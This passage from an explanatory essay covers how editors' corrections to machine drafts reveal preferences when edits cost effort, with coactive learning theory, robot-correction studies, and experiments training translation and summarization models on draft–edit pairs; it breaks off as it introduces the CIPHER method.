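Readers' preferences don't show how strongly the draft shapes the edited text, because they reflect what other people like rather than what the editor wanted. They also vary between studies. Toral cites a 2009 study of a software manual in which participants chose the translation from scratch over the edited one by 63% to 37%, and a 2015 survey of Spanish-speaking immigrants in Canada in which 49% preferred an edited version and 42% the one from scratch.

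A better test would be to ask the editor to choose between the edited sentence and a fresh version written by someone who never saw the draft. Both would have to be free of errors and already on the screen, so that neither choice took more work. Timing also matters, because priming may wear off.

| Why the editor kept the machine's wording | Choice right after editing | Choice weeks later |
|---|---|---|
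| The draft changed the editor's wants lastingly | Edited version | Edited version |
| The draft changed them briefly | Edited version | Fresh version |
| The editor wanted something else but saved the effort | Fresh version | Fresh version |

These predictions assume that the editor would have preferred the fresh wording before seeing the draft. Researchers could roughly check this by giving the same choice to similar translators who had not edited the sentence. If those translators also preferred the edited version, the editor's choice would provide little evidence about anchoring.

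An editor who never thought of using a command would probably also choose the fresh version both times, and so look like someone saving effort. To tell these cases apart, researchers could show all editors the alternative while they work, but let half insert it with one click and make the other half type it. If fewer editors adopt it when they have to type it, effort is part of the explanation.

Researchers could also show translators the machine's version only after they have written their own. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral mention this possibility and say they don't know what would happen. If a translator then replaced their own phrase with the machine's, they could not be doing so to save effort, because keeping their own phrase would take no work. They might be anchored by the machine's phrase or might think it is better.

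## What can be inferred about preference when every change costs effort?

An editor who keeps the machine's wording may like it or may only be saving work, and the edited text looks the same either way. A small model shows what a developer can still infer. Suppose the editor receives a draft $y$, thinks of a few possible versions, including the draft itself, and submits the version $y'$ with the highest value of

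$$u(y') - \lambda\,c(y, y')$$

Here $u$ is how good the editor judges a text to be, considering accuracy and the client's rules as well as taste. The work of turning the draft $y$ into $y'$ is $c(y, y')$, which is zero if the editor leaves the draft alone. The improvement the editor demands for each unit of work is $\lambda$. It is high for a tired, poorly paid translator, who will often settle for a text that is good enough, and low for someone polishing a job application.

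### One editor, four records

An editor, Anna, considers three alternatives to a sentence in an office email, "The meeting has been displaced to Tuesday." The table gives invented values for how good she finds each version and counts the work in edits, as HTER does. The last four columns each subtract a different penalty per edit from her value for each version.

| Version | Worth | Edits | λ = 3 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
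|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft: "The meeting has been displaced to Tuesday" | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One-word fix: "The meeting has been moved to Tuesday" | 7 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Recast: "We have moved the meeting to Tuesday" | 9 | 4 | −3 | 5 | 7 | 8.6 |
| Rewrite: "Something came up on Monday, so let's meet on Tuesday" | 10 | 9 | −17 | 1 | 5.5 | 9.1 |

When effort is weighted at 3, Anna leaves the draft alone. She fixes the word at 1, recasts the sentence at 0.5 and rewrites it at 0.1. A developer would see four different records, even though her preferences are the same in all four cases.

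Anna submits her favorite version only when the weight on effort is lowest. When she fixes the word or recasts the sentence instead, the edit pair still ranks the two texts correctly, because she prefers her version to the draft. Preference optimization assumes only that this ranking is correct. Supervised fine-tuning treats the edited text as the one to reproduce, so at an effort weight of 1 it would train a model to write Anna a sentence that she ranks third out of four.

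### What does a change prove?

If Anna changes the draft, her version must be worth at least as much to her as the draft after she subtracts the cost of the work. Rearranging this gives a lower limit on the improvement:

$$u(y') - u(y) \ge \lambda\,c(y, y')$$

An edit can be stronger evidence of preference than a vote because it takes more effort. Someone who clicks on one of two finished texts may barely prefer it. If Anna makes four edits, and the effort of each is equivalent to 0.5 points of quality, she must find the result at least 2 points better than the draft.

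If she changes nothing, the limit runs the other way. For every version $z$ that she considered,

$$u(z) - u(y) \le \lambda\,c(y, z)$$

This limit is weak for versions that take a lot of work. If each unit of effort counts as 3 points and she leaves the draft unchanged, we can infer that the one-word fix would add at most 3 points, but the rewrite could add up to 27. We can't infer anything about versions she didn't think of.

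The same reasoning applies to the alternatives Anna passed over when she did make a change:

$$u(z) - u(y') \le \lambda\,[c(y, z) - c(y, y')]$$

If $z$ would have taken less work than $y'$, the right-hand side is negative, so she must prefer $y'$. If $z$ would have taken more work, she may well prefer $z$. When Anna recasts the sentence, a developer can conclude that she prefers the result to the one-word fix, provided she thought of that fix. The developer can't conclude that she prefers the result to the rewrite.

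### Separating preference from effort

To calculate these limits, a developer has to know how much weight the editor gives to effort, and a single edit doesn't reveal it. Suppose another editor, Ben, doesn't mind the work and values the four versions at 5, 6, 5 and 1. These are the values Anna gets after subtracting effort with a weight of 1. Ben also submits the one-word fix, but because it is his favorite version. On this draft, the two editors will always make the same edit, so collecting it a hundred times wouldn't tell them apart.

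The units are arbitrary too. Doubling all of Anna's values and the weight she gives effort would leave every choice unchanged. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, describe a similar problem with robots that learn from people. Multiplying a person's preferences by some number leaves the predictions unchanged if the parameter for how consistently the person acts on them is divided by the same number. They therefore fix the overall size of the preferences.

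Researchers can tell Anna from Ben by changing how much effort each edit takes. If all four versions appear as buttons, so that all take the same effort to choose, Anna chooses the rewrite and Ben still chooses the one-word fix. If researchers could set the effort per edit exactly, they could also recover Anna's values. She starts fixing the word when the effort falls to 2 points per edit, so that edit must be worth 2 points to her. She switches to the recast at 2/3 of a point per edit, so its three additional edits add another 2 points, and to the rewrite at 0.2, so its five additional edits add 1.

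Researchers can make editing easier or harder, but they seldom know how much effort an edit takes. Zaretskaya and colleagues found that the number of edits is also a poor measure of that effort.

Another way is to give the same editors a different draft. Suppose both receive "We have moved the meeting to Tuesday." Anna leaves it alone, because going back to the one-word fix would take three edits and make the sentence worse, and the rewrite would take nine edits to improve it by one point. Ben changes it to "The meeting has been moved to Tuesday." This second edit shows that he prefers that wording. Anna's inaction suggests that she had only settled for it when she corrected the first draft.

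Anna's final sentence depends on which draft she starts from, although her preferences stay the same. So effort alone can make an edited text resemble the draft. But the comparison works only if the drafts don't change what she wants. If reading "We have moved" made her like that wording, she would also leave it unchanged, and the developer would wrongly attribute that to effort.

Comparing different people's corrections does not by itself separate preference from effort, because people may differ both in what they prefer and in how burdensome they find editing. The editors in Koehn and Germann's 2014 experiment, for example, worked at very different speeds.

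### Learning from any improvement

A developer who can't measure effort can still rely on the weakest conclusion, that the edited text is better than the draft. Shivaswamy and Joachims built a theory of learning on this conclusion in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012). In coactive learning, a system presents a result, the user returns a somewhat better one, and the system learns from the difference. Their examples include web searches and corrections to a machine-translated wiki page. Their later paper, *Coactive Learning* (2015), describes the user as boundedly rational, meaning the user looks for the best option but searches only some of the possibilities.

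In round $t$, the system receives a request $x_t$ and presents $y_t$, and the user returns $\bar y_t$. The best possible result is $y^*_t$, which nobody may ever see. Shivaswamy and Joachims measure the quality of the correction by how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

$$U(x_t, \bar y_t) - U(x_t, y_t) \ge \alpha\,[U(x_t, y^*_t) - U(x_t, y_t)] - \xi_t$$

$U$ is how much a result is worth to the user, and $\alpha$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. The slack $\xi_t$ allows for corrections that achieve less than this fraction of the possible improvement or make the result worse. In Anna's case, the best version she considered is 5 points better than the draft. The one-word fix gains 2 of those points, so it satisfies the condition without slack for any $\alpha$ up to 0.4. The recast gains 4 and satisfies it up to 0.8.

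Their simplest algorithm, the preference perceptron, describes each text by a list of numbers called features, $\phi(x, y)$, such as its length or how many passives it contains. It gives each feature a weight, presents the text with the highest weighted total, and adjusts the weights $w$ after each correction:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \phi(x_t, \bar y_t) - \phi(x_t, y_t)$$

If the user's version has fewer passives, the weight on passives goes down. The theory assumes that the user's own values also follow some set of weights, $w_*$, which the system doesn't know. The system's average regret after $T$ rounds is how far its results fell short of the best ones on average, and it has an upper limit:

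$$\text{average regret} \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\xi_{\text{avg}} + \frac{2R\,\lVert w_* \rVert}{\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

Here $\xi_{\text{avg}}$ is the average slack per round, $R$ is the maximum length of a feature vector, and $\lVert w_* \rVert$ is the length of the user's weight vector.

The proof has three steps. First, the system always presents the text it scores highest, so the corrected text never scores higher under the current weights. This keeps the length of the weight vector to at most $2R\sqrt{T}$. Second, each correction increases the inner product of the learned weights and the user's weights $w_*$ by exactly the user's gain, so the total gain can't exceed $2R\sqrt{T}\,\lVert w_* \rVert$. Third, apart from slack, each correction recovers at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the presented text's shortfall from the best text, so limiting the total gain also limits the total shortfall.

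Without slack, the limit halves when there are four times as many corrections and doubles when the corrections achieve half as much of the possible improvement. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that no algorithm can improve on the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate in general.

Effort affects the guarantee through the slack. If Anna leaves the draft alone when the effort is set at 3, she gains none of the 5 possible points, so the slack must be at least $5\alpha$. The formula divides the slack by $\alpha$, which gives back the full 5 points. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about drafts that an editor finds too much trouble to improve. The system doesn't learn from these drafts either, because it updates its weights only when the editor changes the text.

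A version of the theorem holds even if corrections are improvements only on average, and *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) proves a similar result for people correcting the movements of robot arms.

To check whether real behavior fits the assumption, Shivaswamy and Joachims used recordings of 16 students answering ten questions with Google. They moved the results each student had clicked to the top of the list and had five people judge each result's relevance. The new order was better for about 60% of the queries and worse for about 10%, and in most of the remaining cases the order hadn't changed. But clicking takes almost no effort, so this study is weak evidence about people who stop editing early.

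*Coactive Learning for Interactive Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Cohen, 2015) applied the theory to translation and found that both regret and translation errors fell as the system learned from such corrections. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to language models, replacing the second term of the limit with the model's errors in ranking pairs of texts.

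Tucker and colleagues used a trained model as the editor because human edits would have been too expensive for their experiments. In some runs, the editor had to return a text even if it had found nothing better than the draft. As the drafts improved, the share of pairs in which the edit was worse than the draft rose to over 35% on a summarization task and over 45% on an assistant task, yet the model being trained still improved. The simulation didn't account for the effort of editing, so the experiments don't show what happens when people leave mediocre drafts alone. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), a later theoretical paper, proposes a setup for learning from user edits and analyzes different algorithms in it.

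### Corrections as choices

A correction could show more than which of two texts the editor prefers if the developer knew what else the editor could have done. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat many kinds of human behavior as choices from a set of options, even when nobody has listed them. For example, someone who switches off a robot could have let it keep running, so they must have expected a worse result if it did.

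Their method needs two things, the set of options $\mathcal{C}$ and a rule $\psi$ that converts each option into something the robot could do. The probability of choosing option $a$ is then

$$P(a \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\psi(a))}}{\sum_{b \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta r(\psi(b))}}$$

where $r$ is how good the person finds the outcome and $\beta$ is how reliably the person picks better options. With two options and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

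Jeon and colleagues distinguish two ways of interpreting a correction to a robot's movement. The narrow interpretation compares only the original and corrected movements. The broad one assumes that the person chose the best of all the pushes they could have given. The broad interpretation extracts more information, but the researchers warn that a robot can draw the wrong conclusions if it is mistaken about which pushes were available to the person.

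Anna's one-word fix shows that ignoring effort is just as risky. Under the narrow interpretation, the developer correctly infers that she prefers "moved" to "displaced". Under the broad one, with all four versions as options, the developer would wrongly infer that she also prefers the one-word fix to the recast and the rewrite. With $\beta = 1$ and Anna's true values, the formula gives the one-word fix a probability of only about 3.5%, so the developer would look for other values that fit her choice better.

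Subtracting the cost of effort solves this problem:

$$P(y' \mid y) = \frac{e^{\beta[u(y') - \lambda c(y, y')]}}{\sum_z e^{\beta[u(z) - \lambda c(y, z)]}}$$

With an effort weight of 1, the one-word fix now has a probability of 57%, the draft and the recast have 21% each, and the rewrite has 0.4%. Ben has different values and gives effort no weight, but his probabilities are exactly the same, so we can't use the formula to identify Anna's preferences from this draft alone.

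Jeon and colleagues also suggest learning from the kind of feedback a person chooses. An editor who discards a draft and asks for a new one has decided not to correct it, perhaps because it was too far from usable. A collection of only edit pairs would leave out this decision.

### Unintended corrections

Roboticists have built working systems that account for human effort. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) studied people who push a robot arm while it carries a cup. Their model of the person rewards good movements and subtracts a penalty for the force of the push, much as Anna's model subtracts a penalty for edits.

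Yet effort drops out of the rule their robot uses to learn. The exact formula, like the last one above, compares the person's choice with every alternative, including the effort each would take. That takes too long to calculate while the arm is moving, so Losey and colleagues use an approximation based on the robot's original path. It includes only the improvement over that path minus the effort of the push. Because that effort doesn't depend on the preferences being estimated, it doesn't affect which preferences fit best. The resulting rule has the same form as the preference perceptron's. The robot can use it without knowing how much the person minds effort, but it learns nothing from the alternatives the person passed over.

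In a study with ten people, a robot that learned from people's pushes needed significantly less pushing than one that always returned to its planned path. But people who push a robot's arm toward the table may also accidentally tilt the cup it is holding, and the robot may treat the tilt as a preference. Losey and colleagues therefore tried having the robot learn only from the feature the person changed most.

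They compared the two rules with twelve people. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, learning one feature at a time gave a more accurate estimate of what people had been asked to teach. When only the height was wrong, that rule made the robot better at leaving the angle alone but worse at learning the height. Participants didn't push significantly less or for a shorter time under either rule.

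Writers rarely change a word by accident, but one change can force another. In Koponen and Salmi's Finnish texts, a new verb sometimes required a new ending on the noun, so the new ending doesn't show that the editor preferred it. Learning only from the largest change could also go wrong with text. In Anna's recast, three of the four edits turn the passive into the active and only one replaces "displaced", but that word may be why she edited the sentence.

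Several corrections may also belong together. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) models people as balancing immediate improvement against the longer-term result. Its participants conveyed their preferences best when the robot interpreted their corrections as a connected sequence. An editor who deletes half a sentence to rebuild it similarly makes the text worse before making it better.

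Effort beyond what a correction needs can be informative. In the study by Bobu and colleagues, the robot calculates the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the features in its model. If the person pushed much harder than that, the correction was probably about something outside the model, and the robot learns little from it. In one example, a person tried to keep a cup upright, but the robot's only feature was distance from the table. With a standard method, the robot learned a false preference about distance and moved erratically. The new method largely avoided this, though the robot still couldn't learn to keep the cup upright.

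The second editor of the safety instruction made seven edits when one would have corrected the meaning. Since each edit took effort, the other six suggest that the editor wanted more than accuracy, perhaps because of taste or a house rule.

### When does the model fail?

The model assumes that editors see what is wrong with a draft. Suppose Anna overlooks "displaced" and thinks the draft is worth 7. With effort weighted at 1, the recast is worth only 5 to her after subtracting the effort, so she changes nothing. A developer who assumed she had noticed the word would conclude she didn't think it worth fixing.

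Making the correction easier wouldn't show why an editor had left a mistake, because a button offering "moved" would also draw her attention to it. Highlighting is a better test, since it points to a possible error but leaves the work of fixing it to the editor. In the 2025 study by Sarti and colleagues, translators with highlights edited more of the planted errors than those without. Unless this difference is due to the small groups, the translators without highlights had overlooked some of the errors they left.

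Finding a fault also takes effort, which the editor has to spend before knowing whether there is anything to fix. If a fault is present with probability $p$, fixing it brings a net gain $g$, and checking takes effort $k$, checking is worthwhile only when $pg > k$. With a gain of 1 and a checking effort of 0.3, it is worthwhile if more than 30% of the sentences are faulty. If a better system then cuts the share of faulty sentences from 40% to 20%, an editor who follows this rule will stop checking. This would explain why people become less vigilant when most drafts are fine, as Biro and colleagues suspected the doctors in their simulation did, though nobody measured whether the doctors weighed effort against gain. The rule also implies that editors should keep checking for rare faults if missing them would do enough harm.

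Some people enjoy rewriting, or feel that they have to change something to earn their fee. For them, the penalty for making an edit is negative. Suppose an editor values "moved" at 7 and "shifted" at 6.8 but gets half a point of satisfaction from each edit. The editor will replace "moved" with "shifted", because 6.8 plus 0.5 is more than 7. The editor considers the edited text slightly worse, so the edit pair ranks the two texts in the wrong order.

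Other editors don't know what they want until they see it. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) points out that coactive learning assumes that the user and the system both have access to every relevant feature at all times. An editor may not realize that the tone of an email matters until a draft gets it wrong. The values in the model would then change during the session, and early and late edits would reflect different preferences.

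Developers can test for some of these failures. If every change takes effort and preferences are stable, nobody should change "moved" to "shifted" in one draft of an email and "shifted" to "moved" in another, because they would have to prefer each word to the other. Someone who enjoys making changes, or whose preferences vary between drafts, might do both. If an editor often reverses changes like this, a developer can't rely even on the ranking in that editor's pairs.

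## How well do models learn from drafts paired with their corrections?

Developers can train a model on edit pairs and see whether its output improves, even if the pairs don't show why someone made a change. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2024) did this with translations in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*. They note that companies typically publish the edited version and discard the machine draft. Developers who later train on the edited text treat it like any other human translation and lose the information about what the editor found wrong.

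Berger and colleagues argue that keeping both a draft translation and its correction gives developers a preference "by construction". An editor writes the correction to improve on the draft, whereas an annotator who compares two finished translations has to work out which is better. Editors don't always succeed, though, and some edits make a correct text worse.

They distrust direct comparisons because of an earlier experiment. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, asked university students to judge 800 German-to-English machine translations of sentences from TED talks. Sixteen students scored single translations from 1 to 5, and 14 students chose between two translations of the same sentence. The table shows the students' agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

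| Agreement | Scores from 1 to 5 | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between students | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between students, adjusted for strict and lenient scorers | 0.28 | no such adjustment exists |
| Between a student's first and second judgment of the same item | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Kreutzer and colleagues describe scores and comparisons as similarly reliable, although Berger and colleagues cite their study as showing that comparisons are less reliable. Scores had a clearer advantage in training, where a translation system gained 1.1 BLEU points from scores and 0.8 from comparisons.

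The study didn't include edits, so it can't show that they are more reliable than either, but it suggests why they might be. The students found it hard to choose between translations that were similar, or similarly bad. A draft and its correction are often nearly identical, and an outside judge could overlook the one word that differs, whereas the editor knows about it from having changed it.

### German and Russian translations

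For their own experiment, Berger and colleagues used edit pairs from two competitions. The 7,000 German training examples were translations of Wikipedia sentences, and the 9,290 Russian ones came from the translation of Microsoft Office. Editors made about 38 edits per 100 words in the German drafts and 14 in the Russian drafts, 57% of which they left unchanged.

The researchers trained Tower-Base, a multilingual language model, in several ways. One was supervised fine-tuning on the edited texts. Another was identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected texts grows, whereas IPO aims for a gap of fixed size:

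$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(g_w - g_l - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

As in the DPO loss, $g_w$ and $g_l$ compare the model's log-probability for each text with the reference model's. The researchers chose IPO because the edited text is preferred every time a pair comes up in training. They also tried dCPO, which adds the fine-tuning loss to the IPO loss, and applied both methods to a model that had already been fine-tuned.

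The quality scores below come from XCOMET-XXL, an automatic metric, using only the source text for comparison. The last two columns give the share of test pairs in which the model assigned a higher probability to the edited text than to the draft, excluding identical pairs.

| Text or training method | Quality: German | Quality: Russian | Edit more probable: German | Edit more probable: Russian |
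|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original drafts | 94.5 | 91.4 | – | – |
| Editors' versions | 97.0 | 93.8 | – | – |
| Model before training | 94.8 | 65.1 | 57.8% | 59.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 97.0 | 93.6 | 61.7% | 57.2% |
| IPO | 97.2 | 72.9 | 68.3% | 62.3% |
| dCPO | 97.5 | 93.7 | 67.6% | 62.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then IPO | 97.5 | 94.4 | 69.9% | 63.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then dCPO | 97.6 | 94.8 | 69.3% | 68.4% |

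Fine-tuning followed by dCPO gave the best quality scores in both languages, although in German it was barely ahead of dCPO alone. IPO alone failed in Russian because the untrained model often translated its instructions instead of the sentence. IPO only requires the correction to be more probable than the draft by a certain margin, and a model can meet that requirement while giving both a very low probability. The model first needs to learn to translate through fine-tuning.

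On the German test pairs, the model gave the edit a higher probability than the draft 57.8% of the time before training and 69.9% after fine-tuning and IPO. Some of the remaining edits may have been matters of taste or changes for the worse, so 100% isn't necessarily the right goal. The Russian test results moved in the same direction, but the changes weren't statistically significant.

All the evaluation used automatic metrics. A smaller version of XCOMET was also used to choose when to stop training, which could have favored methods that score well on it, though Google's MetricX gave broadly similar results. The best German model scored higher than the editors' versions, but only human readers could determine whether it translated better than the editors or the metric missed something they cared about.

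### Why did the drafts become more likely too?

Fine-tuning on the German edits also made the uncorrected drafts more probable, although the model was never trained to imitate their errors. Berger and colleagues attribute this to how similar the drafts and edits are. In the safety instruction, the draft and the first editor's version share eight of their nine words, so training on the correction also teaches the model most of the draft.

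Suppose this training raises the probability of each shared word from 0.6 to 0.7 and that of "before" from 0.4 to 0.5, while "after" falls from 0.4 to 0.3. (These numbers are invented.) The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, so the dangerous draft changes by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.6}\right)^8 \times \frac{0.3}{0.4} \approx 2.6$$

The correction becomes 4.3 times as likely, but the draft also becomes 2.6 times as likely. The model has learned that "after" is a worse choice, but it hasn't learned to avoid the draft.

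The measured gaps in probability between edits and drafts were small. Before training, the average word fragment in a German edit was about 5% more probable than one in the draft. Fine-tuning increased this to 8%, and adding IPO increased it to 17%. In Russian, fine-tuning narrowed the gap. The model was learning to translate into Russian almost from scratch, which made every plausible translation more likely, and more than half of the "edited" Russian texts were unchanged drafts.

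IPO alone had the opposite side effect in German, making the edits less probable along with the drafts. Lowering the probability of one sentence may also lower that of a similar one, or the model may shift probability to other translations. This helps explain why the two steps worked well together. Fine-tuning made the edits more probable, and preference optimization then kept the drafts' probability down.

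### Training on the changed words

Another approach is to treat the changed words differently from the rest. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) did this with medical notes. Software from Abridge AI drafted the notes from recorded conversations with patients, and doctors and scribes corrected the drafts as part of their normal work. In one case, the patient had said that the chest pain was gone, but the draft had only "chest pain", and the user changed it to "Denies chest pain."

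The method, called SALT, lines up the draft with the edited note and sorts the words. Training makes the words that the user kept or added more likely, as in ordinary fine-tuning. For a word that the user removed, the loss is

$$-\log(1 - p)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives that word. The loss is about 2.3 when $p$ is 0.9 but only 0.1 when $p$ is 0.1, so the model has a strong incentive to stop predicting words that users delete.

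Yao and colleagues had 1,279 training examples from seven physicians, in which users had changed only about 6% of the text. They used ROUGE-1 to measure how many words the model's new notes shared with the edited ones. SALT, which also trains on the original drafts, scored 58.4, compared with 57.8 for fine-tuning on the edited notes alone. In a separate comparison using GPT-2, a small language model, SALT scored 39.4, fine-tuning 38.1 and DPO at most 37.9.

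Yao and colleagues suspect that DPO did worse because it penalizes the whole draft, even though users kept most of its words. *SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024), a later paper on clinical summaries, similarly warns that DPO rewards and penalizes many of the same words when an edit is small. Shared words before the first change, like "The device must be switched off", aren't a problem because the reward and penalty cancel out. But a model predicts each word from those before it, so shared words after the change don't cancel. With the note about chest pain, DPO would make "chest pain" more likely after "Denies" and less likely at the start of a note. The experiment used a very small model and little data, so it doesn't show that DPO handles edits badly in general.

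Fine-tuning on the edits also made the model worse at its earlier task. Its ROUGE-1 score on the conversations it had originally learned from fell from 36.1 to 34.3. Mixing in some of the old examples and applying SALT to both sets raised the score to 36.3.

The users received no instructions on how to edit, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a user was fixing an error or following a personal preference. They recommend separating the two, with error corrections used for the model that everyone shares and preferences for a personalized one.

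### Can a model learn a company's terms?

Edits to terminology are a useful test because they are guided by an outside standard, not just the editor's taste. *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues, 2025) uses corrections from the software company SAP. SAP's dictionary lists 27 German translations of "transfer", including *Übertragung* for data and *Übergabe* for goods. The right one depends on the context and the company's style guides.

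The researchers collected 123,518 English–German examples in which the draft used one translation from the dictionary and the editor replaced it with another. They first fine-tuned Tower-Base on the edited sentences, then continued training with extra weight on the terms, with or without a comparison to the rejected draft.

| Model | Chose the editor's term |
|---|---|
| Random choice from the dictionary | 24.9% |
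| Tower-Base before training | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 with the dictionary entries | 37.1% |
| GPT-4.1 without them | 43.5% |
| Tower-Base fine-tuned on the edits | 53.7% |
| The same, with extra weight on terms | 55.8% |
| The same, also compared with the draft | 56.3% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning. Putting extra weight on terms helped further, and using the drafts added only about half a point more, although only the version that used the drafts was significantly better than the fine-tuned model. Giving GPT-4.1 access to the dictionary made it choose a listed term more often but the editor's term less often.

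After fine-tuning, the model used a term from the dictionary 94.4% of the time, but in 34.4% of cases that term was the one the editor had rejected. Fine-tuning had the same weakness in the 2024 experiment, where it taught the model the edited text without teaching it to avoid the draft.

Some of the remaining errors may be terms that another editor would have accepted. Berger and colleagues say that the choice of term varies from editor to editor, even among professionals who know the terminology, but the test counts only one editor's choice as correct.

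### Why do some models mostly copy the draft?

Developers can also train a model to do the editing itself, a task called automatic post-editing. The model receives the source and a machine draft and produces a corrected version. In *Confident but Wrong*, Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026) trained small models to do this for low-resource languages, mainly Sinhala. The human editors could make stylistic changes but didn't have to.

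The model copied the draft word for word in 71.5% of 200 literary sentences that all needed an edit, and matched the human version in only 4%. The next table shows how many edits per 100 words would be needed to turn each text into the human editor's version, so lower numbers are better.

| Drafts | Unedited draft | Model's version | Model's version with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala, literature | 25.0 | 25.9 | 25.0 |
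| Sinhala, poor drafts | 59.2 | 56.9 | 55.2 |
| Tamil, news | 20.6 | 21.8 | 20.7 |
| Marathi | 22.9 | 22.2 | 21.7 |

The last column shows the results of a test of whether any of the model's edits were useful. As the model writes, the researchers penalize every word that doesn't appear near the same place in the draft. A penalty of 2, for example, makes such a word about a seventh as likely relative to the draft's words. If a moderate penalty produces a better text than the draft, the model must have learned some useful corrections. This happened with the poor Sinhala drafts and the Marathi ones. On the literary texts, the model did best when it left the draft unchanged.

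The model's confidence didn't help identify its good edits. On the literary texts, it gave an average probability of 0.81 to words it changed correctly and 0.80 to words it changed unnecessarily.

Wijesiri and colleagues suspect that the model failed on the literary texts because editors had corrected the same kind of passage in conflicting ways, which left it no stable rule to learn. They describe their evidence for this as correlational. They don't think that style alone explains the failure. About half of the human edits to the literary texts were subjective, but the share was nearly the same for the Wikipedia texts, where the model's changes helped. Removing the stylistic edits from the literary training data also didn't solve the problem.

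Copying the draft is a sensible response to such data. Suppose editors replace a certain word 60% of the time, choosing equally often among three alternatives. Each alternative then has a 20% probability, while the original word has 40%. A model that always picks the most likely word will keep the original, even though most editors would have changed it. The measure also rewards copying, because it compares the output with one editor's version and counts a different but equally good correction as a mistake.

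*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that NVIDIA trained to edit chatbot answers. The model often returned an answer unchanged, although none of the human editors had done so. Wang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning encouraged this copying, because people keep most of the words in an answer and a model that copies it gets those words right. They therefore created training pairs in which an unchanged copy was the rejected text and a real edit was the chosen one.

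### Do readers prefer the edited text?

These experiments show that models can learn to produce text closer to the edited versions, but they don't show that other people prefer those versions. In the study of medical notes, two medical students ranked the output of different models on 25 examples from an older dataset. For privacy reasons, no human judges rated the notes from the users' own work.

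When Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024, it also assumed that edits improve an answer. Annotators chose between two answers and sometimes edited the one they chose to improve it. Meta ranked the edited answer above the chosen one, and the chosen one above the rejected one. As with an edit pair, the edited answer ranked first because it had been edited, without another reader comparing it with the original.

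Wang and colleagues had separate annotators comment on each answer, then asked editors to revise the answers by following those comments rather than their own preferences. The researchers left out answers that most annotators considered perfect or useless, because the perfect ones needed no changes and the useless ones needed a complete rewrite.

Some editors changed what they personally thought needed changing instead of following the comments. Wang and colleagues classified these as bad edits and paired them with later versions that followed the comments. The bad edits shortened the answers by an average of 122 characters, while the good ones lengthened them by 33. The researchers suggest that editors found it easier to delete text than to write more. The labels show whether an editor followed the comments, not whether a new reader would prefer the result.

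The best evidence that readers prefer edited text comes from creative writing. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, hired 18 writers with formal training to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative nonfiction by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The writers had to improve the text as they saw fit, with no limit on the number of edits. They assigned each edit to one of seven categories, such as clichés, awkward wording or unnecessary explanation. One writer objected to phrases like "seemed to amplify" where "amplified" would do.

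Twelve of the writers later ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs: the original, a writer's edit and a language model's edit. They didn't know which version was which and never judged a paragraph they had seen before. Three of them ranked each set of versions.

| Version | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Edited by a writer | 1.50 |
| Edited by a language model | 1.99 |
| Unedited | 2.51 |

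The writers' edits came first in 65% of the rankings, and the unedited paragraphs came last in 60%. The judges hadn't made the edits they ranked, but they had similar training and had all worked with the same list of faults. Readers who enjoy ornate prose might have chosen differently. The judges agreed with each other only moderately. The writers also differed in how much they edited. When three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, one made about 9 changes per paragraph and the other two made about 6.

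The language models in this study learned from examples of the writers' edits in their instructions, without any further training. They used the examples first to find weak passages and then to rewrite them. In half of the sets, the models only rewrote passages that a writer had already marked. Their average rank was the same either way, so Chakrabarty and colleagues concluded that the models had more trouble writing good replacements than finding weak passages. For example, when a writer would have replaced a cliché with a fresh image, the models usually just put it in simpler words.

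## Can an assistant learn a user's tastes from that user's edits?

A model trained on many people's corrections learns what suits most of them. Anna's favorite version of the office email began "Something came up on Monday", which some of her colleagues would find too casual, so an assistant that writes for her has to learn from her own edits. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this without changing the model. In its framework, PRELUDE ("preference learning from user's direct edits"), a language model drafts text and the user edits it. The system then infers a short written description of the user's taste and adds it to the prompt for later drafts.

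Fine-tuning a separate model for each of millions of users would be expensive and could weaken safeguards that developers tested before release. A written description of a user's tastes avoids both problems, and the user can read and correct it.

### How does CIPHER work?

People write differently to a friend than to a boss, so a single description per person is not enough. CIPHER, the method that Gao and colleagues built on PRELUDE, stores a description for each past task and reuses those from similar tasks. For each new document, it goes through these steps:

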